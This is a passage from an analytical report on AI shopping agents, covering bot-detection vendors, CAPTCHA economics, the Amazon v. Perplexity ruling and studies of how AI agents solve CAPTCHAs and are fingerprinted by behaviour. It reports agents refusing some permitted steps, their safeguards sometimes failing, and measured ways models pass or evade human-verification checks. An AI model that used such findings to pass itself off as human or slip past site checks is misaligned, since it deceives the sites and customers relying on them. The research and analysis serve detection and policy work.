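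The most striking result, the contrast between 77.4% and 7.9%, depends heavily on how Arkose defines an agent. Arkose counts named products as agents and all other automation as bots, so an attacker's homemade agent counts as a bot. Suppose Arkose had seen 1,000 sessions from named agents, 774 of them legitimate, and another 1,000 from homemade attack agents. Counting both groups as agents would halve the legitimate share to 38.7%. Gosschalk told Hinton that the definition explains "a meaningful part" of the gap, but said most sessions from commercial agents aren't attacks, even though they look like sessions from attack bots.

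Instinct is Arkose's best evidence for that claim. A site that refused every session rated medium or high risk would have turned away 968 of every 1,000 Instinct sessions without stopping any known attacks. Arkose says Instinct got such high risk ratings because it uses techniques common among attackers. But the ratings were Arkose's own, so the figure also shows how wrong a specialist's risk rating can be about one product.

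It doesn't show that such ratings fail in general, because the same techniques may still point to attackers in the rest of the traffic. The absence of attacks is also weaker evidence than it appears. Gosschalk writes that Instinct's invitations circulated through venture capital networks, which are not typical of the public. Muse had been available for about three weeks when the quarter ended, and a cardholder may not notice a fraudulent payment until the next statement.

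### Whether behaviour reveals purpose

HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026), from a rival seller, partly supports and partly undermines this view. It puts the rates of benign and malicious automation within half of one percent of each other. Unless both rates are tiny, an automated visitor is about as likely to be harmless as harmful, so detecting automation reveals little about whether a visitor is harmful. But the report also compares a shopping assistant that races through a checkout with a fraud operation doing the same. It notes that "the behavior is the same" and only the intent differs, so judging behaviour alone would not tell them apart.

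A site can't observe intent, so it has to infer it. Hinton asked Gosschalk what would give away a purchase that Muse made with a stolen card. "At the agent level, often nothing," Gosschalk replied, adding that the same is true when a person does it. The clues would be the account's history, mismatched payment details and velocity. A shop's fraud score and velocity checks already use those clues, and both rely on human limits. Judging behaviour replaces the assumption that a customer is human, but it keeps some assumptions about how customers act.

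Gosschalk's comparison with people is a fair defence, since no bank can read a human customer's mind either. The approach also works well against large-scale abuse. Pogorelec reports that Cequence's behavioural analysis blocked 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts at one consumer brand in 31 days, and that about 82% of that traffic had scored too low for conventional bot detection to catch. Those attackers had to repeat themselves, but a thief who already controls an account may need only one transfer, which gives the bank much less behaviour to judge.

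Some of the proposed signals are also better at detecting automation than intent. Modi, writing for Arkose in *Intent, Not Identity*, argues that an agent reveals itself by how it passes a CAPTCHA, including its timing. That may well expose an agent, but Arkose itself argues that signs of automation don't show bad intent. To show intent, timing would have to differ between honest and dishonest agents, and Modi gives no figures to show that it does.

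An agent's purpose may soon be harder for outsiders to check. Meta plans to encrypt Muse's conversations so that even Meta can't read a customer's instructions. Arkose's report concludes that behaviour will then be the only evidence of intent. If so, sites will have more need to judge behaviour, but nobody will be able to compare Arkose's labels with what customers asked for. A mandate would still help where one exists, because it records the customer's wishes separately. Gosschalk told Hinton that full verification needs the agent's identity, evidence that the customer delegated the task, and a check on behaviour.

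### Raising the attacker's cost

The same companies make a second argument that doesn't require a site to work out anyone's purpose. *Verification Systems Face an Identity Crisis*, in Communications of the ACM, describes AI as making CAPTCHAs obsolete. hCaptcha replies that CAPTCHAs also slow attacks and make them more expensive, so they can be useful even if some programs pass.

Suppose a fraudster tries stolen passwords on a shop's login page. One attempt in 1,000 succeeds, and each captured account is worth $5, so an attempt earns half a cent on average. If passing the CAPTCHA costs one cent, the fraudster loses money even with a program that passes every time. An attack is profitable only while p × v > c, where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, v is the value of a success and c is the cost of an attempt. Arkose Labs makes the same argument, claiming that attackers adapt and return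 if they are merely detected, but not if their costs rise.

Johannes Ullrich, dean of research at the security training institute SANS, supports this reasoning and doesn't sell CAPTCHAs. Ullrich installed Cloudflare's version on a site that programs had been scraping. He accepts that attackers can often get past a CAPTCHA, but says the right one makes the effort greater than the data is worth.

A small cost can also distinguish between visitors when a fraud score can't. A customer whose agent is buying $96 shoes would hardly notice an extra cent, while someone making a million login attempts would owe $10,000. The argument is much weaker when each success is valuable. If a captured account were worth $5,000, an attempt in the example would earn $5 on average, and one cent would deter nobody. The cost of passing a test also tends to fall as AI gets cheaper. hCaptcha says it discards or updates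 any test that programs begin to solve more often, much as the inventors of the CAPTCHA proposed in 2003. A test that stops honest agents also loses the shop a sale.

hCaptcha reports that total attack volume regularly falls by 70% to 90% after sites install its business product, but this before-and-after comparison isn't a controlled test. Companies tend to buy protection when attacks are unusually heavy, and some of those attacks would have subsided anyway. Others may have moved to different sites, which helps the buyer but doesn't reduce fraud overall. The product also includes invisible detection, so it's unclear how much of the fall came from raising attackers' costs.

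### What a site would do

Arkose advises a site to set its policy page by page. Its software can allow a visitor, monitor it, challenge it with a test, slow it down or block it. A site might let an agent fill in a contact form, for example, but slow down its transfers and challenge it when it tries to add a credit card. Gosschalk suggests that companies first find out whether their systems count agents separately from other bots, then check what happens when an agent searches, logs in, creates an account and pays.

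Most visits would face few extra checks under such a policy. In a sample of 281,627 agent visits that Cequence examined in mid-October, 85% involved only reading pages or comparing products. *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees* (Southern, 2026) reports a similar pattern in HUMAN Security's data, with most agent requests going to product and search pages. Cequence recommends saving extra checks for payments, new payees and changes to who controls an account.

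GitLab, a platform for software developers, has applied this principle using Arkose's risk scores. According to an older version of GitLab's *Arkose Protect*, a risky sign-up could face up to three stages of identity checks, while a sign-in that looked malicious still went through, and administrators could see its score. GitLab expects fewer than 10% of users to be rated high risk, according to its current documentation. If many customers began using agents like Instinct, that share could rise without any increase in abuse, and GitLab would have to recalibrate.

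Gosschalk gives a practical reason for sites to make these decisions themselves. In Gosschalk's tests, Muse and Instinct both declined to add a credit card because it involved personal data, but were willing to log in to a bank account and transfer money. A bank would want nearly the opposite, since transfers are often irreversible and cards come with strong fraud protection. The agents' safeguards also sometimes failed, and their makers can change them without telling the bank.

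When critics object that purpose remains uncertain, holders of this view reply that some businesses can tolerate more uncertainty than others. Davies says that a bank will have different controls from a retailer. A shop that earns $10 on a legitimate order and loses $40 of stock on a fraudulent one breaks even when the chance of fraud is 20%, because 0.8 × $10 equals 0.2 × $40. A bank that gains $5 from handling a $5,000 transfer, and bears the whole loss if a thief sent it, breaks even at about 0.1%. If both estimate a 2% chance of fraud, the shop should accept the order and the bank should stop to check the transfer.

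This reply is sound but incomplete. Different thresholds let each business choose the mistake that costs it less, but they don't make the 2% estimate more accurate. Gosschalk says that the business usually bears the loss when someone misuses an agent, and that the law is unsettled. So many of the companies Arkose talks to are less willing to let agents log in at all.

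## The dispute over whether sites may shut agents out

Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes a shopping agent, argues that an agent has the same permissions as the customer using it, so a business that won't let the agent log in also turns away the customer. Amazon argues that a shop may choose which outside software it deals with, whatever the customer has agreed to. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, and the case led to the first ruling by a US federal appeals court on whether an agent's visit to a website can break the country's main anti-hacking law.

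### The agent as the customer's tool

Perplexity argues that a customer who may order dog food through an Amazon account may also use software to place the order, since people already shop through browsers, which are software. It told the appeals court that its agent acts no differently from a person visiting the site in a browser, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026). It also compared the agent to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address and card details at checkout, as Rijo reports in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026).

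The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and three other organisations supported Perplexity. In *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation*, their lawyers McSherry, Noble and Crocker (2026) argue that a law against hacking shouldn't give companies like Amazon a veto over how people use public web pages. The brief cites work on price-comparison sites and ProPublica's 2016 investigation of Amazon's shopping algorithm. The lawyers worry that if a company could make using a tool a hacking offence by objecting to it, people who compare prices or investigate companies would need permission from the businesses they were examining.

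Perplexity also says Amazon's motives are commercial, accusing it of trying to stifle competitors to its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads, according to Atkins (2026), in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*. SiliconANGLE (2025) suggested that Amazon could lose tens of billions of dollars in advertising if agents browsed its site in place of people. Amazon would therefore gain from keeping agents out even if it had no security concerns, though that doesn't show its stated concerns are false.

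The comparison with a browser gets weaker as the agent does more. Safari enters an address that the customer has already chosen, while Comet's agent can search for a product and buy it on the site. McSherry and colleagues point out that anyone can read most of Amazon's pages without logging in, but the court order they opposed concerned the password-protected parts of the store. Those parts matter most to the dispute because a fraudster can do far more harm by ordering from somebody else's account than by reading a product page.

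### The site's right to refuse

Amazon argues that a customer's permission isn't enough to let an agent use its site. In September 2026 its spokesperson Lara Hendrickson said that apps which buy from other businesses for customers should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions" about taking part (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Hendrickson compared them to food delivery apps, which a restaurant can decline to work with even when a diner has authorised the order.

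The statement was about Muse, Meta's personal agent. Meta declined Amazon's request to remove its store from Muse, and Amazon began blocking the agent on 20 September. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) gives Amazon's reasons as security, privacy and transparency. According to Constantin, Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself, collects account data and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can't see passwords or payment methods, because they go into secure storage that the agent can use without reading. Both could be right, since Meta might store login details without the AI model ever seeing them. An independent audit would be better evidence of how safe that storage is than either company's statement.

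Amazon also complains that agents bypass its personalised pages and show people products without regard to their shopping history. That may make shopping worse, but customers can judge that for themselves, and it isn't a security problem. Operating openly isn't enough to get an agent admitted either, since Amazon also bars OpenAI's signed agent. Amazon's position therefore depends mainly on the claim that a business may refuse an agent for its own reasons.

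Banks have a stronger security case, because a fraudulent transfer can cost far more than an unwanted parcel. Hale (2026), in *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts*, describes agents already operating inside accounts. In Britain, press reports in November 2026 said that HSBC, Barclays, Lloyds, NatWest and Nationwide restrict agents. The argument for such restrictions is that a bank should be able to keep agents out until it knows they are secure and who pays when they go wrong. A bank can restrict agents now without opposing them permanently. NatWest, for example, is also one of the six banks behind the joint principles on shopping agents.

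Some banks leave the choice to the customer but try to shift the risk to them, which protects the bank's money more than the customer's. *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (Collins, 2026) reports that the banks have told customers to stop giving agents their financial details, and have said customers are on their own if an agent makes a mistake or somebody hacks it.

### Terms that ban agents

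eBay has put its refusal into its contract with users. Morton (2026), in *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents*, first reported the change, which eBay posted on 20 January 2026 and applied to existing users from 20 February. The agreement already banned robots and scrapers that lacked eBay's permission. The new wording adds "buy-for-me agents", bots driven by language models and "any end-to-end flow that attempts to place orders without human review", as quoted in PYMNTS's *eBay Blocks Use of AI ‘Buy-For-Me’ Agents*.

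The clause is ambiguous about an agent that fills a basket but leaves the customer to check and place the order. If "without human review" applies to everything in the list, eBay allows this. If it applies only to the last item, an agent driven by a language model breaks the rules even if the customer reviews its work. Either way, the mention of human review shows that eBay still wants a person to approve a purchase.

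eBay can also make exceptions by giving permission. EMARKETER's *Ebay joins Amazon in tightening control over AI shopping agents* says the ban presumably excludes ChatGPT, because eBay had partnered with OpenAI to try out its Operator agent, but does apply to shopping tools from Amazon and Perplexity. Amazon thus wants to decide which agents may enter its own store while its agents face the same kind of restriction at eBay.

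A contract governs people who have agreed to it, but doesn't stop a program from loading a page. In December 2025 eBay had put a similar ban in the policy its site gives to robots and agents, according to CX Network's *eBay puts third-party AI agents on watchlist*. If an agent company ignores such a policy, the site needs either a way to block the agent or a law to enforce the refusal, and Amazon tried both against Perplexity.

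### Amazon v. Perplexity

About a year before the lawsuit, Amazon had reportedly asked Perplexity to stop using agents in its store. SiliconANGLE wrote that Perplexity agreed but started again when it released Comet. Amazon then tried technical blocks and a formal letter demanding that Perplexity stop, but neither worked, and Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying.

Much of the argument concerned the user-agent string, a short text that a browser sends to a site to identify the visiting software. Amazon wanted Perplexity to use one that would reveal when a customer had switched on the agent, but Perplexity declined. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), Amazon said such a string would have let it block the agent, so Perplexity had an obvious reason not to provide one.

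Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025. It accused the company of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). Amazon also asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would keep Comet's agent out while the case continued.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted the order, though she called the question close. She followed a 2016 case, Facebook v. Power Ventures. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that this precedent lets a platform withdraw an outside company's access even if users willingly gave that company their passwords. On this reasoning, Amazon's refusal overrode its customers' consent.

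Perplexity appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. By 17 March two of the court's judges had suspended the order, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, so it lasted little more than a week. Trade associations for retailers, airlines and news publishers filed briefs, as did civil liberties groups. Amazon called Comet "a textbook violation" of federal and state law (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot*).

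At the hearing on 11 June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers, and added, "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy." Judge John Hinderaker asked, according to Stockopedia, whether an AI agent ever has intent. He said the 1986 law was "not really built" to consider AI.

On 4 August the three-judge panel ruled for Perplexity and cancelled the injunction. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, in a petition that called the tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

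Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court on 21 September, the day after it began blocking Muse. Constantin writes that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted, and that Amazon now relies on contract law rather than hacking law. The accusation is unproven, but it could matter a great deal because the August ruling depended on a description of how Comet works.

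### Who enters Amazon's computers

To win under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer, lacked or exceeded authorisation, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Amazon's servers count as protected computers because they are used in interstate commerce. The Ninth Circuit decided the appeal on the first requirement alone and didn't decide whether a customer can authorise an agent that Amazon has refused.

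The Supreme Court had held in Van Buren v. United States (2021) that to access a computer means to enter the system itself or a particular part of it, such as a folder or database. The judges therefore asked who entered Amazon's system when Comet went shopping. McSherry and colleagues had described Comet as three separate parts: a browser on the customer's computer, an agent called the Assistant inside that browser, and AI systems on Perplexity's servers. The parts work together as follows:

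1. The customer asks the Assistant to find an item on Amazon.
2. The browser requests a page from Amazon's servers and displays it on the customer's computer.
3. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
4. Perplexity's servers work out what to do next and send the Assistant an instruction.
5. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, which contacts Amazon again if it needs another page.

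Only the browser communicates with Amazon. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) quotes the court's conclusion that "Perplexity itself does not directly communicate with Amazon's servers". The customer's password stays on the customer's device, according to the brief.

Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers chose the steps, so the Assistant's actions were Perplexity's own. The judges disagreed, saying that receiving screenshots and sending instructions don't by themselves amount to entering Amazon's computers. They said the Assistant couldn't be the one that entered either, because the law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer and they read that word as meaning a person. They called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", which left the customer as the one who entered Amazon's computers.

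If a shopper describes the shelves to a friend over the phone and picks up whatever the friend suggests, most people would say the friend has guided the trip without entering the shop. The court's reasoning is similar. But the shopper hears each suggestion and can ignore it, while Comet's instructions go to software that carries them out, possibly while the customer is doing something else. The comparison supports the court's narrow point about who entered the site, but it is much less helpful for deciding who should be responsible for what happened there.

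The court also explained why Power Ventures didn't settle the matter. In that case, the company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook, and the court had assumed access and mostly discussed authorisation. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that the judges also considered a case about BrandTotal, whose browser extension passively collected data that Facebook had already sent to users. Comet's agent is more active than the extension, but in both cases the user's computer stood between the company and the site.

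The CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for lawsuits, so courts resolve real ambiguity in it against liability, which favoured Perplexity. If Comet's visits were unauthorised access, customers might also be committing a crime by helping, and the judges doubted that Congress had wanted that. California's computer crime law defines access more broadly, but the judges held that it too concerns the person who causes the access.

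Amazon's evidence of harm also failed to persuade the court. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product. The judges found this rather abstract and thought customers would blame the Assistant, since they had chosen to use it. They called the evidence of cybersecurity risk limited. Amazon had every reason to present its best examples, so their weakness counts against the claim that Comet was already endangering customers. But Amazon asked for the injunction at the start of the lawsuit, and months of evidence-gathering could produce more.

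### What the ruling leaves open

The judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win its claims under two computer crime laws, given what they had been told about Comet. They wrote that they did "not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that there has been no trial and that the court could rule differently if a developer had more control over its agent.

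The design of an agent may therefore decide whether a site can use hacking law against the company behind it.

| How the software reaches the site | Who accesses the site |
| --- | --- |
| The customer's browser contacts the site, and the company's servers send instructions to the browser (Comet) | The customer, according to the August ruling |
| An extension only collects pages that the site has already sent to the user (BrandTotal) | Not the company, according to a district court in 2022 |
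| The company's own systems act on the site (Power Ventures) | The company, though the court assumed this without much analysis |
| The company runs the agent on its own servers, which contact the site directly | Undecided, but the company is at greater risk |
| The customer's browser contacts the site, but the company controls most of what the agent does | Undecided |

Which computer loads the page is an odd basis for a security rule. Two agents could buy the same shoes for the same customer with the same risk of fraud, yet the law might treat the one on the customer's laptop as the customer's visit and the one on a company's servers as unauthorized access. The second agent may be safer if the company maintains its servers better than customers maintain their laptops. The distinction makes sense for a law about access to computers, but it doesn't help a bank decide which agents to trust.

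Contract claims are also still available, since the court said in a footnote that Amazon can regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon has told people who sent Muse to its store that access by an unauthorised agent violates conditions "to which our customers have agreed", which would put the customer in breach. Perplexity's success creates the same problem for its users, because if they are the ones who enter Amazon's computers, they may also be the ones who break its rules. The law professor Eric Goldman raises this problem in comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026).

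Amazon is unlikely to want to sue thousands of its own shoppers. It could try suing Perplexity instead, for example for wrongly inducing customers to break their contracts with Amazon. WSGR Data Advisor lists this claim, known as tortious interference, among those the ruling leaves open, along with claims for interference with Amazon's property and claims under a copyright law that forbids bypassing technical protections.

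Earlier cases suggest that such claims can succeed. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ, a data company, holding that collecting public pages from LinkedIn wasn't unauthorised access. But later that year a district court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ, according to Ropes & Gray. Goldman recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce seats. He wonders whether Amazon should therefore win on other grounds, or whether under the new reasoning Ticketmaster would have had to pursue the brokers instead.

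Goldman warns that if many sites use contracts to ban particular tools, ordinary people could face serious legal trouble for failing to check the rules of every service they visit. Goldman also accepts that sites need some power to keep out hostile visitors, but expects them to claim more than they need. A clear refusal at the checkout, like Amazon's message about Muse, is fairer to customers than a contract clause they have never read.

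The ruling doesn't require Amazon to let any agent in, either. Amazon may still block Comet by technical means, and Ropes & Gray advises businesses to strengthen their terms, bot detection and rate limits. But Amazon's first blocks against Comet failed, and the court order was meant to make up for that. Without such an order, a site's ability to refuse agents depends largely on whether it can recognise them.

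### What each side concedes

The two sides are closer than their public statements suggest. EFF accepts that Amazon might have other viable claims against Perplexity, but objects to treating a customer's use of a tool as hacking. It also grants in its brief that people have a legitimate interest in the privacy of their browsing history. Perplexity acknowledges that the Assistant relies on instructions from its servers, which makes it more than an ordinary browser feature. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which also filed a brief against Amazon's reading of the law, welcomed the ruling as a win for user control "whatever you think of Perplexity or AI".

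Amazon accepts outside shopping apps that operate openly and have the seller's agreement, and eBay will admit agents that have its permission. The remaining disagreement is over whether the customer's permission should be enough when the site refuses access.

Better evidence about harm should influence both sides. If agents lost passwords or placed unwanted orders much more often than customers do themselves, they would be harder to describe as ordinary tools, and a site would have good grounds to refuse them even if the customer objected. The security case for a general ban would weaken if independent tests found that agents stored login details safely and made few costly mistakes. Banks would also need a clear rule about who pays for the remaining mistakes.

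Such evidence might not be enough for Amazon, because a shop that earns money from advertising has a reason to refuse even a perfectly safe agent. Amazon's reasons would be easier to judge if it published the security conditions a competitor's agent would have to meet.

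## Can a site still tell an agent from a person?

When an agent such as Muse doesn't identify itself, a site can show a CAPTCHA puzzle or silently check the visitor's browser, typing, scrolling and mouse movements. The puzzles have become much less effective since 2024. The silent checks still separate agents from people almost perfectly in published experiments, but those experiments involved few people and only software that the researchers had chosen in advance.

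### What AI models score on puzzles

Google's reCAPTCHA v2 asks visitors to pick out the pictures that contain an object such as a bus. In 2024 Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer of ETH Zurich published *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, which later studies cite as evidence that vision models can solve reCAPTCHA v2. General-purpose agents were less capable at first. In *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs*, a 2025 test by Roundtable, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 60% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 56% and GPT-5 28%. Gemini solved 56.3% of the fixed grids, but no model solved more than 1.9% of the challenges in which one object could extend across several squares. Agrawal writes in *Guilty until proven human* that the test was small, with 75 trials and 388 attempts. Agrawal helped to run the test and works at Proof of Human, a company with an interest in whether sites can recognise people.

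In May 2025, *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues) tested agents on 225 puzzles of 20 kinds. The best agent solved 40.0%, while people solved 93.3%. Within a year, newer models were solving up to 90% of some kinds of puzzle in that collection, and some of the same researchers designed a harder set. In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026), people solved 98.8% of the new puzzles and the best agent solved 5.9%.

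That agent, which used GPT-5.2, cost $6.02 per puzzle, according to the project page for *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*. Each success therefore cost about $102, enough to make most bulk abuse unprofitable. But *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) points out that several of these puzzles depend on animation or timed clicks, which a series of still screenshots can't convey. A low score may therefore reflect how the agent views the page rather than the model's ability to solve the puzzle. If so, scores could rise quickly once agents get a continuous view of the screen.

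Static puzzles were already unreliable by June 2026, when *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten kinds of CAPTCHA. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.0% of puzzles on uncluttered pages and 79.2% when distracting material surrounded them. On harder versions of five of the puzzles, it solved 62.0%. The easiest task was reading distorted text, the classic CAPTCHA. Four of the five leading models scored 100% on it, and the fifth scored 97.75%.

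TuringSpace is the best guide to late 2026 because it covers models released that autumn. Its 125 tasks, such as moving a sofa around the corner of a corridor, require an understanding of space. People solved 94.1% of them. With reasoning set to medium, GPT-6 Astra solved 74.1%, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 65.3% and Gemini 4 Argon solved 57.9%. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra reached 83.2% on one of the three sets of puzzles, about 11 points below the 94.1% human score.

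Another test from November, *GestaltBench* (2026), examined puzzles that require combining scattered visual cues into a whole. Seven people solved 66% of its prototype CAPTCHAs and three AI models averaged 21%, but those models didn't include the strongest ones in TuringSpace. The models beat the people on one family of puzzles, by 83% to 57%. They scored zero on another, but people solved only 32% of those puzzles, so a site using them would turn away about two in three customers.

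| Puzzle test | Date | AI result | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Luo and colleagues | May 2025 | 40.0% (best agent) | 93.3% |
| *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* | February 2026 | 5.9% (best agent) | 98.8% |
| Song and colleagues, uncluttered pages | June 2026 | 90.0% (best model) | Not in the main comparison |
| *GestaltBench* | November 2026 | 20.8% (average of three models) | 66.1% |
| Ding and colleagues | November 2026 | 74.1% (best model) | 94.1% |

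Each test uses its own puzzles, so the table doesn't show a steady trend. It suggests that designers can still find puzzles that models fail, but that each set soon stops working. Ding and colleagues describe the older collections as largely solved. They also found that a small model's success rate on their tasks rose from 1.6% to 33.1% after training on puzzles of the same kinds. A site that adopts a new puzzle should expect models to get better at it too.

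Repeating a test helps less than the theory in the original CAPTCHA paper implies, because that theory assumes that each round is an independent chance to fail. GPT-6 Astra solved all three versions of 58.4% of the tasks. If its failures were random, the figure would have been about 41% (0.741³). The model evidently solves some kinds of puzzle reliably and repeatedly fails others, so a site gains little by repeating a kind that the model can solve. Three rounds of randomly chosen kinds would stop about 59% of the model's attempts but would also reject about 17% of people, after more than a minute and a half of puzzles.

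These scores measure what a model can do when researchers tell it to try. A customer's agent may refuse to try, as ChatGPT Agent does, and Gemini 4 Argon refused a few of the tasks in TuringSpace. A fraudster can choose software that doesn't refuse. A puzzle that capable models can solve may therefore block legitimate customers' agents while admitting the fraudsters' agents, which the site most wants to keep out.

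### How people and agents solve the same puzzle

A site can also check how the visitor reached the answer. Song and colleagues ran eight of their ten puzzles a second time and accepted a correct answer only if the recorded clicks and drags were consistent with solving the puzzle. Claude Opus 4.6's success rate fell from 88.0% to 23.8%, and GPT-5.4's fell from 65.8% to 26.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 45.0%, down from 71.3%.

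These are large drops, but the main comparison includes only AI models, so it doesn't measure how many people the stricter rule would block. A rule that rejects unusual mouse movements could block quite a few. The models are also older than the ones in TuringSpace.

*Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) compared people with AI agents on 30 short tasks, most of them from cognitive psychology. The researchers gave the tasks to 97 people and to three agents, each of which completed the set 50 times. On 13 tasks, the agents' scores were statistically indistinguishable from the people's. The researchers then trained a program to tell the two groups apart, using either the scores or details of behaviour such as the order of clicks and the reaction to a mistake.

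They measured success by AUC, the probability that the program ranks a randomly chosen agent as more agent-like than a randomly chosen person. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On the 13 matched tasks, scores alone gave 0.55, barely better than guessing, while behaviour gave 0.88. An AUC of 0.88 still means that in about one pair out of eight, the person looks more like an agent than the agent does. A site that refused customers based on one task would make many mistakes, though it could combine several tasks.

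Three of the four researchers, including Agrawal, work at Proof of Human. Their results also show how the advantage might shrink. An AI model trained on 10.7 million human decisions passed as human in 44% of its runs on three of the tasks, while none of the ordinary commercial models exceeded 20%. Further training on one task made models even more humanlike at it, but most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers changed the task. It would therefore be harder for an agent to pass as human on a site that changes its tests often.

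Rmus and colleagues found no significant difference between people and agents on two picture CAPTCHAs, including one with objects spread across several squares. This is hard to reconcile with the Roundtable test, in which the same three models almost always failed that type against Google's live service. The set-ups differed, and a pass rate evidently depends on the set-up as well as the model, which is a reason to distrust any single figure for how well AI solves CAPTCHAs.

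### Recognising agents without a puzzle

Silent checks don't require the customer to solve a puzzle. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) tested seven agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, on a website built to record how visitors behaved. Each agent made 1,000 visits, divided among booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. For comparison, 56 university students did the same tasks on their own computers.

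The researchers trained a program to label each visitor as human or as one of the seven agents. They scored it by F1, which reaches 1 only if the program labels every visitor correctly. Using browser traits such as fonts and screen size, the program scored 0.82. It confused agents that ran on the same computer, because they often had identical traits. Using typing, scrolling and mouse behaviour, it scored 0.999. People typed more slowly and much less evenly than any agent, and only people moved the mouse continuously from one click to the next.

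Agents may be as slow as people over a whole visit, as Xu and Li found, but still behave differently during it. An agent spends its time deciding what to do and then acts abruptly. Behavioural biometrics can detect this difference, but a check on visit length would miss it.

Wang and colleagues also tested Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots. Cloudflare fully blocked one agent, Manus, but the other six finished their tasks. The researchers' own program recognised all seven, though the comparison favours it because it had been trained on those same agents. Cloudflare's controls mainly target crawlers it already knows, and they probably caught Manus because Manus identifies itself. The test didn't cover Cloudflare's paid service. Xu and Li note that in July 2026 the company also introduced Precursor, which analyses behaviour throughout a visit. The result suggests that small sites shouldn't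 assume the free controls keep agents out, but it doesn't show how well commercial detection works in general.

Browser traits performed better in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026). The paper's method examines a single visit and ignores behaviour. It was trained on 1,370 records from AI agents, ordinary automation tools and the researchers' own browsers. Used alone, browser traits identified the source 93.1% of the time, compared with 59.6% for network addresses and 45.4% for the way the software sets up an encrypted connection. Combining all three raised accuracy to 99.3%.

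The two studies disagree about browser traits partly because they tested different agents running in different places. An agent that runs on its maker's servers tends to have a distinctive and stable set-up, unlike one that runs in the customer's own browser. Fayolle and colleagues found the same division in their network data. They could recognise the agents on remote servers but confused the local ones. Agents that people install on their own laptops are therefore the hardest to recognise without watching what they do.

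Xu and Li tried to distinguish people, agents and ordinary scripts. They recorded 720 visits to their test shop and extracted 40 features from each, covering the browser, timing and behaviour. Four statistical methods averaged 95.8% accuracy on tasks and people that weren't in the training data. They sometimes confused scripts with agents, but never confused either with a person. One method labelled all 600 test visits correctly.

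| Study | People | Software | Best result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | 56 students | Seven agents | F1 of 0.999 from behaviour, 1.000 with browser traits added |
| Fayolle and colleagues | The researchers' own machines | Agents and automation tools | 99.3% accuracy from network and browser traits |
| Xu and Li | Twelve participants | Three agent set-ups and six script set-ups | 95.8% average accuracy, 100% for the best method |

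Xu and Li also tested a reverse CAPTCHA, which agents should pass and scripts should fail. It consists of a question about a report of roughly 800 words. Eight language models answered 96.5% of the questions correctly, typically within 1.4 to 6.1 seconds, while two simple scripts answered 21% and 4% correctly. A person could answer too, but would need minutes to read the report. Such a test could help a site that wants to admit agents but not scripts. It wouldn't expose an agent posing as a person, because the agent could answer as slowly as a person would.

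### Why laboratory accuracy may not carry over

Only 24 of the 600 test visits in Xu and Li's study were by people, and these came from four participants who made six visits each. The method classified all 24 correctly, but a method that misjudged 12% of human visits would still do so about one time in twenty. The perfect score is therefore compatible with an error rate that no shop could accept. The evidence is even weaker because repeat visits by the same person are not independent tests.

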